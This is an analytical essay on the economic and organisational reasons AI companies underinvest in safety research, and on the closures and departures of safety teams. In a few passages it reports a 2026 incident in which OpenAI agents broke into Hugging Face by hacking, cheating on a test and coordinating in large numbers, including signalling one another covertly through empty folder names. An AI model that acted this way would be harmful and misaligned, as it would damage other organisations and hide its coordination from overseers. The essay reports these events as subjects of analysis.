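Competition could make a company cut precautions that it would otherwise choose to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show how in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

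score = skill − safety

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory somewhere from 0 to 1, depending on "enmity". With full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the maximum skill is 1, each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and every team knows how skilled the others are. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead in skill, because if it chose more, the second team could win by dropping its own precautions. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the lead shrinks to one sixth and the chance rises to 83%.

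More information can make the race more dangerous. If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster in the same example is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams give up some safety for a slightly better chance of winning when they can't tell how close the race is, but they give up nearly all safety when they know they are almost level.

The danger is smaller when skill matters more than risk-taking. In the model, raising the maximum skill from 1 to 3 cuts the chance of disaster with two fully informed teams from 67% to 30%. Less enmity also reduces the danger. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In the model's terms, this is a promise to give up enmity towards such a rival.

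These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. Two of the assumptions are that only the first AI matters and that making AI safer always slows development. The second is false for work like InstructGPT, which made OpenAI's model both less harmful and more attractive to customers.

Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing their AI systems. The race model could explain this, but so could poor management or a shortage of testers. The reports also don't show whether companies take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, which is the race model's more distinctive prediction.

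### Rewards for what managers can measure

A company may also get less safety work than it wants for itself. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how this can happen, using a model of an employee with several tasks. The employer can't observe effort directly, so it pays a salary plus a bonus based on measured results. The employee has limited effort to give, so putting more into one task makes it harder to work on another. If the employer can measure results on only one task, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the rest.

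Consider a researcher who works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and divides her time as the company asks, with 30 hours for capability and 10 for safety. An hour of capability work is worth $200 to the company, and each of the 10 safety hours is worth $400. Her week is worth

30 × $200 + 10 × $400 = $10,000

The company now offers a bonus for raising test scores. She works 45 hours, all of them on capability, and her week is worth $9,000 to the company before it pays the bonus. She works harder and her test scores improve, but the company is worse off. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary when important work is hard to measure, even if it could easily measure the rest.

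They also consider dividing the tasks between people, so that an employer can reward measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from work that is harder to measure. A separate safety team does this, but if executives are rewarded for revenue and product launches, they have the same reason to favour capability teams when they set budgets.

Economists have tested the central prediction outside AI. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), by Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka, describes a field experiment in Chinese factories in which workers were offered bonuses for quantity while inspectors secretly checked quality. Workers gave up some quality for quantity, although the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Those paid by the piece changed less, presumably because they already had a reason to work fast. The experiment supports the prediction,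 but it can't show how strongly AI companies reward measurable research or how much safety work they lose as a result.

### When customers bear the cost

AI companies often sell their models to other businesses, which face the consequences of the models' mistakes. For example, a travel agency that builds a booking assistant on a language model might lose customers when the assistant gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one such provider serving several competing firms.

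The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes with the other firms for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money but don't directly cost the provider anything. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. A firm's cost of producing one unit of its product is

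c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the amount of safety data used to train the firm's version of the model, b is the cost that more data can reduce, and β determines how quickly that cost falls. The rest of the cost, a, would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

Data from the provider helps every firm, but less than the firm's own data would, because it fits the firm's task less well. Suppose there are eight firms, each wants the equivalent of five batches of safety data, and everyone pays the same price per batch. If the provider buys x batches, each firm gets the equivalent of √(x + 1) batches.

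| | Cheapest arrangement | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Batches the provider buys | 15 | 3 |
| What they are worth to each firm | 4 | 2 |
| Batches each firm adds | 1 | 3 |
| Total bought by everyone | 23 | 27 |

The provider stops at three batches because, in this example, bargaining gives it only half of what its investment saves the firms. A fourth batch would save the firms 1.9 batches together, but the provider's half would be worth 0.95 of a batch, less than the fourth batch would cost. The firms would be willing to pay the provider to buy more, but they bargain separately and nothing requires them to share the cost.

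Products are equally safe in both columns because the firms make up the difference at greater expense. But the provider does a fifth of the safety work that would be best for the industry, and its safety team would presumably be smaller too. If the firms do no safety training of their own, the provider's underinvestment can make the products less safe.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from the others. This is compatible with the race model because the two models concern different dangers. Tsoy considers frequent, limited errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risk. In the race model, one disaster ends the competition for everyone. Competition could therefore improve a chatbot's legal advice while making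 a catastrophe more likely.

Tsoy derives these results from equations and doesn't test them against what companies spend. Some of the results depend on modelling choices. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's (2025) earlier model of a provider and a single firm, weak safety regulation can reduce investment in safety. In Tsoy's model a minimum standard never does this, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining.

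### What companies gain from safety research

The team in the first example needed to bring in another $30 million to pay for itself. Some safety research does bring in money. Better training methods make models more useful, as InstructGPT showed. Customers also avoid unreliable models. Trout notes that finance companies are slower to adopt models for important work because the models make things up, so a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

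A good safety record can protect a company's reputation and help it recruit. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive research on the inner workings of models attracts technical staff, even if most customers never notice it.

Regulation and liability also give companies reasons to invest in safety research. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for safety, which encourages companies to develop the tests themselves. But companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass, so more research on testing doesn't necessarily mean better protection.

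The effect of liability depends on how the law assigns it. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the customer firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability increases investment in safety if safety work can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new cost may shrink the business and reduce that investment. Insurance weakens the incentive to prevent everyday accidents, most of which existing policies probably cover, according to Trout. Those policies exclude many catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, but a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to fear the full cost.

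Most of these rewards are greatest for work on faults that people notice often, so companies are likely to neglect work on rare disasters. Trout finds some support for this in the survey by Grace and colleagues. When the examples of safety research included work on biased AI, about as many participants wanted more safety research, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that researchers consider work on catastrophic risks especially neglected. This is a reasonable inference about researchers' opinions, but it doesn't show what companies do.

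### Which research the rewards favour

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 safety papers by subject and considered the companies' reasons for and against each kind of research. The table summarises their findings, which describe the companies in 2024.

| Kind of research | Papers | Commercial reasons for it | Commercial reasons against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful models, fewer offensive answers | Some methods are years from use |
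| Interpreting what happens inside models | 19 | Recruitment, rules on explaining decisions | May hasten burdensome rules |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual situations | 10 | Use in high-stakes work, fewer embarrassing failures | Can reduce peak performance |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Regulators increasingly require it | A failed test harms the company's reputation |
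| Making models honest | 3 | More reliable products | Some methods are still very theoretical |
| Limiting models' tendency to seek power | 3 | Lower risk of liability for serious accidents | May make models less useful |
| Designing AI with stronger guarantees of safety | 2 | Few in the near term | Speculative and slow |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | Privacy law, fewer damaging leaks | Doesn't make models more useful |
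| Building small models with deliberate faults to study | 1 | Few | May alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Systems that cooperate well are valuable | Blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Could allow use of models the company doesn't trust | Suggests that the models have unwanted intentions |

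Companies broadly publish more papers in the safety areas they have stronger commercial reasons to research. This is weak evidence that those reasons shape what companies study, because Delaney and colleagues knew the paper counts when they assessed the reasons, and it is easy to find a reason for something that has already happened. Paper counts also understate some kinds of work. For example, a company may keep research on robustness secret so that attackers can't learn from it.

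Commercial reasons don't explain everything in the table. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on interpretability, although its competitors faced similar markets and laws. Its researchers also pioneered the study of deliberately faulty models. This work offers a company few rewards and could increase its legal exposure, because a court may judge a company more harshly if it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues did not analyze the values of staff and leaders, but they acknowledge that Anthropic's values and history may explain its interest in interpretability.

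Another gap is in research on what happens after a product's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety research increasingly concerned training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers covered areas where AI in everyday use could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

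Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies its products' harms may produce evidence for lawsuits against it. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which draws attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. But the universities, which had no such products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas. This may be partly because academics can't get companies' records of how people use their models.

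The commercial explanation fits the individual subjects better than it fits the total. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gives the companies 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
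| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |

The share of papers on accuracy was twice as high at the companies as at the universities, while the share on misinformation was about a third as high. Inaccurate answers drive away paying customers, while the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people. However, the counts are small and come from searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they include papers that mention a subject without studying its safety and leave out whatever companies learn from monitoring their products but don't publish.

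Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares are more consistent with companies supporting safety research when it also helps their business than with the profit motive simply driving it out. However, companies' greater willingness to publish safety results probably raises their share.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that AI companies would remain slow to study deliberately faulty models, interactions between AI systems, and designs with stronger guarantees of safety. They expected somewhat more work on honesty, power-seeking, forgetting and control. These predictions can be checked against later papers, unlike the explanations in the table. OpenAI's recent advertisement for an honesty researcher is consistent with the prediction about honesty, but a single vacancy is very little evidence.

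In 2024, Delaney and colleagues thought companies would have little incentive to study interactions between AI agents because nobody would know whose system to blame. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, showed how much this neglected area can matter, though in that case all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

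## What has happened to safety teams inside AI companies?

Since 2024, OpenAI has closed at least three teams concerned with the effects of advanced AI, and several well-known safety researchers have left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly criticised their former employer. These events are rare evidence of how companies act when safety work competes with products, but they are easy to misread because a closed team's work may continue elsewhere in the company and researchers who stay attract little attention.

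### The departures that created Anthropic

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the founders said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment, so this account of the split comes mostly from the people who left.

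The group that left OpenAI intended to continue capability research. Amodei has said its members believed that models would keep improving as they used more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model the right values. The split therefore created a new employer for safety researchers that also competed with OpenAI.

In the race model, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. Amodei answers with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He made this argument in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument depends on rivals copying Anthropic's precautions as well as its products.

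### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both resigned and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

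A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. Kahn's sources were about half a dozen anonymous people who knew how the team worked. Outsiders can't check their account without OpenAI's own records, but it agrees with what Leike said under his own name.

The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce even with those records. Spread evenly, 20% over four years is 5% a year, and OpenAI measured it against the computing it had in July 2023. If its computing had tripled by the second year, the team's share of the new total would have been only

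5% / 3 = 1.7%

OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing in the pledge's last two years, so a low share in the first year doesn't prove that it had broken the pledge. But it closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left. Whatever alignment research it did afterwards, nobody outside the company could tell whether the pledge still applied.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its wider research. Another co-founder, John Schulman, took charge of alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to alignment research. Leike and Schulman had both led this work, but within three months of each other they gave opposite accounts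 of the company's support for it. Conditions may have improved after Leike left, or the two men may have wanted different things.

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Its leaders had certainly thought of the danger, so unawareness can't explain what happened to the team. Leike's account fits the incentive explanation better, because his team had to compete with products for the same processors.

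### Closures and reorganisations at OpenAI

The Superalignment team was the first of several that OpenAI broke up or reorganised.

| Team | Main task | What happened | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Closed in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams |
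| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Closed in February 2026 | Other teams, and its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them | Work divided by subject in July 2026, but OpenAI denies closing the team | Senior staff in existing teams |

Of the four teams, only Superalignment and Preparedness did mainly technical safety work. AGI Readiness worked largely on policy, and Mission Alignment was closer to communications. A critic who counts all four as lost safety teams is using a broad definition of "safety team".

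Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company when the team closed. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

OpenAI has also created senior safety posts. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and it filled the post early in 2026. The salary was higher than the top of any OpenAI range in the earlier comparison of safety and capability jobs.

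In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems at OpenAI, and Saachi Jain became interim head. OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

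Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models and that this would give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This argument is reasonable because researchers who work beside the people training a model can find faults while they are still easy to fix. Google DeepMind's safety team has also moved closer to production.

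The drawback is that one executive, Glaese, now answers for both producing new models and making them safe. Holmström and Milgrom's theory gives a reason to keep such tasks apart. If OpenAI judges her mainly by new models, which are easy to see, she will have less reason to work on preventing accidents, since that work is hard to see. Whether integration helps safety depends on how OpenAI judges her, which it has not made public.

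The Preparedness team is the most disputed case. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. Different senior people are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

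Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks, which could make hazards that span several fields easier to miss. The break-in at Hugging Face combined cheating on a test, hacking and cooperation among hundreds of agents, and a specialist in any one of these might have missed the danger. But a biologist who works with other biologists may judge a biological risk better than a general team would, and Jain can bring the specialists together. Much depends on whether someone has the time and responsibility to look for risks that combine several fields.

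### Agreements not to criticise the company

For years, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason not to say why they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

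Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms for current staff and released most former staff from them.

Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 it said it would stop using them, and it let people who had signed one disclose that they had.

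Former staff became freer to speak in mid-2024. Their silence before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content, and a rise in public criticism afterward wouldn't prove that conditions had worsened.

### Resignations from Anthropic

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* links this to Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars, its military work and its acceptance of money from authoritarian governments. That explanation is the article's own. In the passage it quotes, Sharma names no decision he opposed, and he says he saw the same difficulty in himself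 and in society.

The article also calls Sharma's team the group responsible for keeping Anthropic's models safe, which exaggerates what the company lost. His team did research, while a larger Safeguards organisation runs the protections on Anthropic's products.

Jacob Coxon made a more direct accusation when he resigned in September, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Davis reports in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

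Coxon and Hubinger apparently had similar views of the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. Someone who expects a catastrophe may resign to avoid contributing to it, or stay because safety work inside the company seems the best way to prevent it. Resignations therefore reflect researchers' trust in their employer, or their hope of changing it, more than their beliefs about AI risk.

Coxon may have had more influence by leaving than he would have by staying. Ghaffary says his departure added to public anxiety about AI, and within days Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development. But the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed many people, so Coxon's resignation was not the only cause.

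### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has had fewer public disputes over its safety teams. In early 2024 it created a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which brought together existing and new teams. Later that year its AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together these figures mean that the team nearly doubled:

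1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90

This growth received far less attention than the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team a few months earlier. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, but added that Google had acted very responsibly.

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, clashed with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper didn't meet its standards for publication. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

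Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of the members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company. As at OpenAI, closing the team didn't mean dismissing its members. But people who join a product group take on its deadlines, and Meta's statement doesn't show how much of their time still went to safety.

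At xAI, even a few departures could remove much of the safety staff. In January 2026, CNN reported that three people in senior safety roles had left xAI in the weeks before an outcry over sexualised images of real people made with its chatbot, Grok. Mentat later put xAI's whole safety team at two or three people. The departures may have weakened xAI's safeguards, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they were the reason Grok could make the images.

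Counting public departures is a poor guide to where safety staff are most likely to leave. Suppose one company loses 16 of its 200 safety staff in a year, or 8%, while another loses three of its six. If one in eight of those who leave writes a public letter, the first company will probably face two damaging news stories and the second none.

If Anthropic's safety team had kept pace with the company's growth, it would have roughly 225 researchers, and the resignations of Sharma and Coxon would amount to less than 1% of them. Others may have left quietly. To tell whether safety staff leave unusually often, we would also need to know how many capability researchers left over the same period. None of the companies has published the number of departures from both groups.

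People who leave one company's safety team often join another's. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, so their departures weakened OpenAI's team without shrinking the field.

### Staffing after the July 2026 incidents

After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That was about 3% of its workforce at the end of September, and nearly four times McAleese's 2025 estimate of the number of technical safety researchers at the company. The move shows that Anthropic could reassign many people quickly once it had a visible problem to fix.

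However, few of the 150 would count as safety researchers, and reliability and privacy are also things customers pay for. The move could have made Anthropic's models and data considerably safer without changing the share of its research staff who work on safety.

OpenAI's changes are harder to connect to the incidents. Wired reported the merger of safety and research on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the merger can't have been a response to the attack. OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work after the attack, but described the change as streamlining, according to the Financial Times. It also paused some training, which gave its safety staff more time without adding to their number.

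Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. They would add to the number of people examining its models without appearing in any count of its safety staff.

In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public benefit, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, the 5% would be worth $75 billion. But the fund isn't mainly for funding safety jobs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit, and gives help for workers affected by AI as an example of what the fund might support.

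This leaves open who will pay for safety research that has no commercial value.

### Anthropic's public benefit report and its critics

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. In October 2026 it released its *2026 Public Benefit Report* on how well it was serving that purpose. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith" and promises a new report every year.

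The first of the report's five "pillars" is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", which is a goal, not a claim of success. Mowshowitz responds with a section headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved", and Hubinger's comments on superintelligence show that some of Anthropic's own safety staff would agree.

Davis quotes the report's admission that Anthropic's safeguards still block many legitimate researchers, and that checking a person's credentials can take days or weeks. This admission is useful, but it concerns safeguards that block too much, and it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could control a model that tried to deceive it.

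Other critics doubt that the legal structure will restrain the company. Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* note that Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. A yearly report can describe such a conflict afterwards, but readers would have to trust Anthropic's account of its choices.

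On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, "MisAnthropic". It accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. If the charge about employees is right, some may have joined because they expected more from Anthropic's safety commitments than it would deliver. The signatories included Nobel laureates and people who disagree about how fast AI should advance. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

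Criticism has also come from former allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the newly public Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed to its huge computing deals and weaker commitments on safety. Amodei cited safety measures that cost the company money, including strict limits on biological information, support for a California safety law and a delay to its model Mythos. He called the computing deals ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic had handled some of its public statements and lobbying badly. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures were costly and considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

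### Who can delay a release?

A safety team can find a serious fault and still be unable to stop a launch. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee on safety and security the formal power to delay a release until the committee was satisfied that the model was safe. Chen has promised safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions, which gives them influence but not a veto.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power can fail in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board wasn't trying to stop a release, but a committee that tried to stop a popular one could meet similar resistance from staff whose shares gain value if the company succeeds.

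Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports. The race model describes this reasoning. Kaplan may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but the change removed a rule that safety staff could have cited against a launch.

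Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals and reports whether it has met them. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted version, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Staff can therefore notice a missed goal that the public can't see, but this doesn't allow them to delay anything. The trust has indirect power through the board. It was set up to choose a majority of the directors, so that people with little financial interest in Anthropic's success would have the final say over the board.

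The delay of Mythos shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model, but not whether safety staff could have forced the delay if executives had opposed it.

A safety team's authority can matter more than its size. Suppose a large team finds 80% of serious faults before release, but executives act on only half of its warnings. The team then prevents 40% of the faults from reaching the public. A smaller team that finds 60% of the faults prevents 54% if executives act on 90% of its warnings. Safety staff who are moved into other teams might find as many faults as before, but the company could still become less safe if nobody senior enough to delay a launch hears about the faults.

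## Which studies could tell the explanations apart?

Counting safety staff can't show why there are so few, because all four explanations predict that few researchers will work on safety. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers do. The other 95% may have judged the danger correctly, overlooked part of it, preferred the rewards of capability work, or found no safety post open. A change in the share is about as hard to interpret. If it rose to 8% after an accident, researchers might have become more worried, or managers might have approved more posts.

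The explanations predict different results if one condition changes and the others stay the same. The table shows what each would predict for capability researchers at an AI company if it were the complete explanation.

| Explanation | They receive well-calibrated risk estimates | They learn of a failure they hadn't considered | Safety posts offer equal pay and computing | The company opens more safety posts on present terms |
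|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Little change, because their own estimates were about right | Little change | Little change, because they see little need for the work | The posts are hard to fill |
| Unawareness | Little change, unless the estimates reveal new dangers | More of them want safety work | Little change | The posts are hard to fill |
| Incentive | Beliefs may change, but job choices don't | Beliefs may change, but job choices don't | Many more want safety work | Few of them apply |
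| Hiring limit | More may apply, but no more get posts | More may apply, but no more get posts | More may apply, but no more get posts | Qualified people soon fill the posts |

The four explanations often predict the same result, so a single test rarely tells them apart. For example, if researchers read accurate risk estimates and carry on as before, any of the four could still be right. The overestimation explanation is easier to test on people who already work on safety. If they overestimate the risk, accurate estimates should make them less worried and lead some of them to leave.

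### An experiment with two kinds of information

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody has a record of calibrated forecasts about human extinction, so the experiment would need forecasts of nearer events, such as an AI company's agents breaking into another organisation within a year.

Each researcher would first list every way she can think of in which AI systems now in development could do serious harm. The experimenters would then randomly give her one of three texts, all about equally long and vivid:

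- **Comparison:** an account of a failure that is on her list.
- **Calibrated estimates:** an account of a failure on her list, with forecasts of how likely such failures are.
- **Unfamiliar failure:** an account of a failure that isn't on her list.

Each of the last two texts differs from the comparison text in only one respect. The comparison text is needed because spending five minutes reading about an accident might by itself make a researcher more worried.

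A good unfamiliar failure is real, specific and hard to guess. According to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, OpenAI's agents had no tool for messaging one another in the summer of 2026, so they created empty folders and used the names as messages. Many researchers have now read about that case, so the experimenters would need less well-known ones. They would also have to allow for researchers forgetting to list failures they know about. Asking the researchers afterwards whether they knew about a failure helps only a little, because many failures seem obvious once described.

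The experimenters would measure beliefs by asking for forecasts they can check within a year. They would measure job choice by having researchers choose between job offers. To measure behaviour, they would check a year later who had applied for safety work or moved to a safety team.

Participants may also guess what the experimenters hope to hear and answer accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a useful precaution. Some participants used an AI tool to co-write stories that made a distant policy risk personal, such as an attack on satellites. A placebo group used the same tool to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, so they experienced the same novelty and effort without the message. In an experiment on AI researchers, an organisation with no known position on AI risk could also run the study, and a different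 organisation could ask the follow-up questions.

### How many researchers the experiment needs

Suppose 10% of the comparison group would switch to safety work, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, known as 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

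The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Three groups would need about 600 people, a large part of the relevant workforce. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's job openings in March 2026. If research made up the same share of the company's 5,300 employees, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers, including those already working on safety.

Recruitment makes the problem worse. If 15% of those invited took part, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the experimenters would have to invite 4,000 researchers. Those who accepted might also be unusually interested in the subject. To address this, the experimenters could pick a random sample of the people who didn't reply, offer them good pay, follow up persistently, and check whether their answers differ.

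A smaller experiment could detect only a large effect. With 50 people per group, switching would have to rise from 10% to about 32%. Asking the same questions before and after the reading helps, because it removes much of the variation between people. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, the experiment would need about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

However, someone in the comparison group may hear about the unfamiliar failure from a colleague. Giving everyone on a team the same text makes this less likely, but teammates tend to think alike, so each person adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' answers, the number of people needed per group rises by 45%, from 196 to 284.

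Actual job moves are rarer than statements of willingness, so studying them requires far larger samples. If 2% of capability researchers moved to safety in a year and the information doubled that to 4%, an experiment would need about 1,140 people per group to detect the increase, which is probably more than any one company could supply.

### What earlier experiments found

Most experiments with information about AI risk have studied the general public. In Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), 10,800 people in three experiments saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about it without lowering concern about immediate harms.

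Which danger an experiment describes also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. An experiment that told researchers only about extinction might therefore find no effect, even if those researchers would have responded to a more concrete failure.

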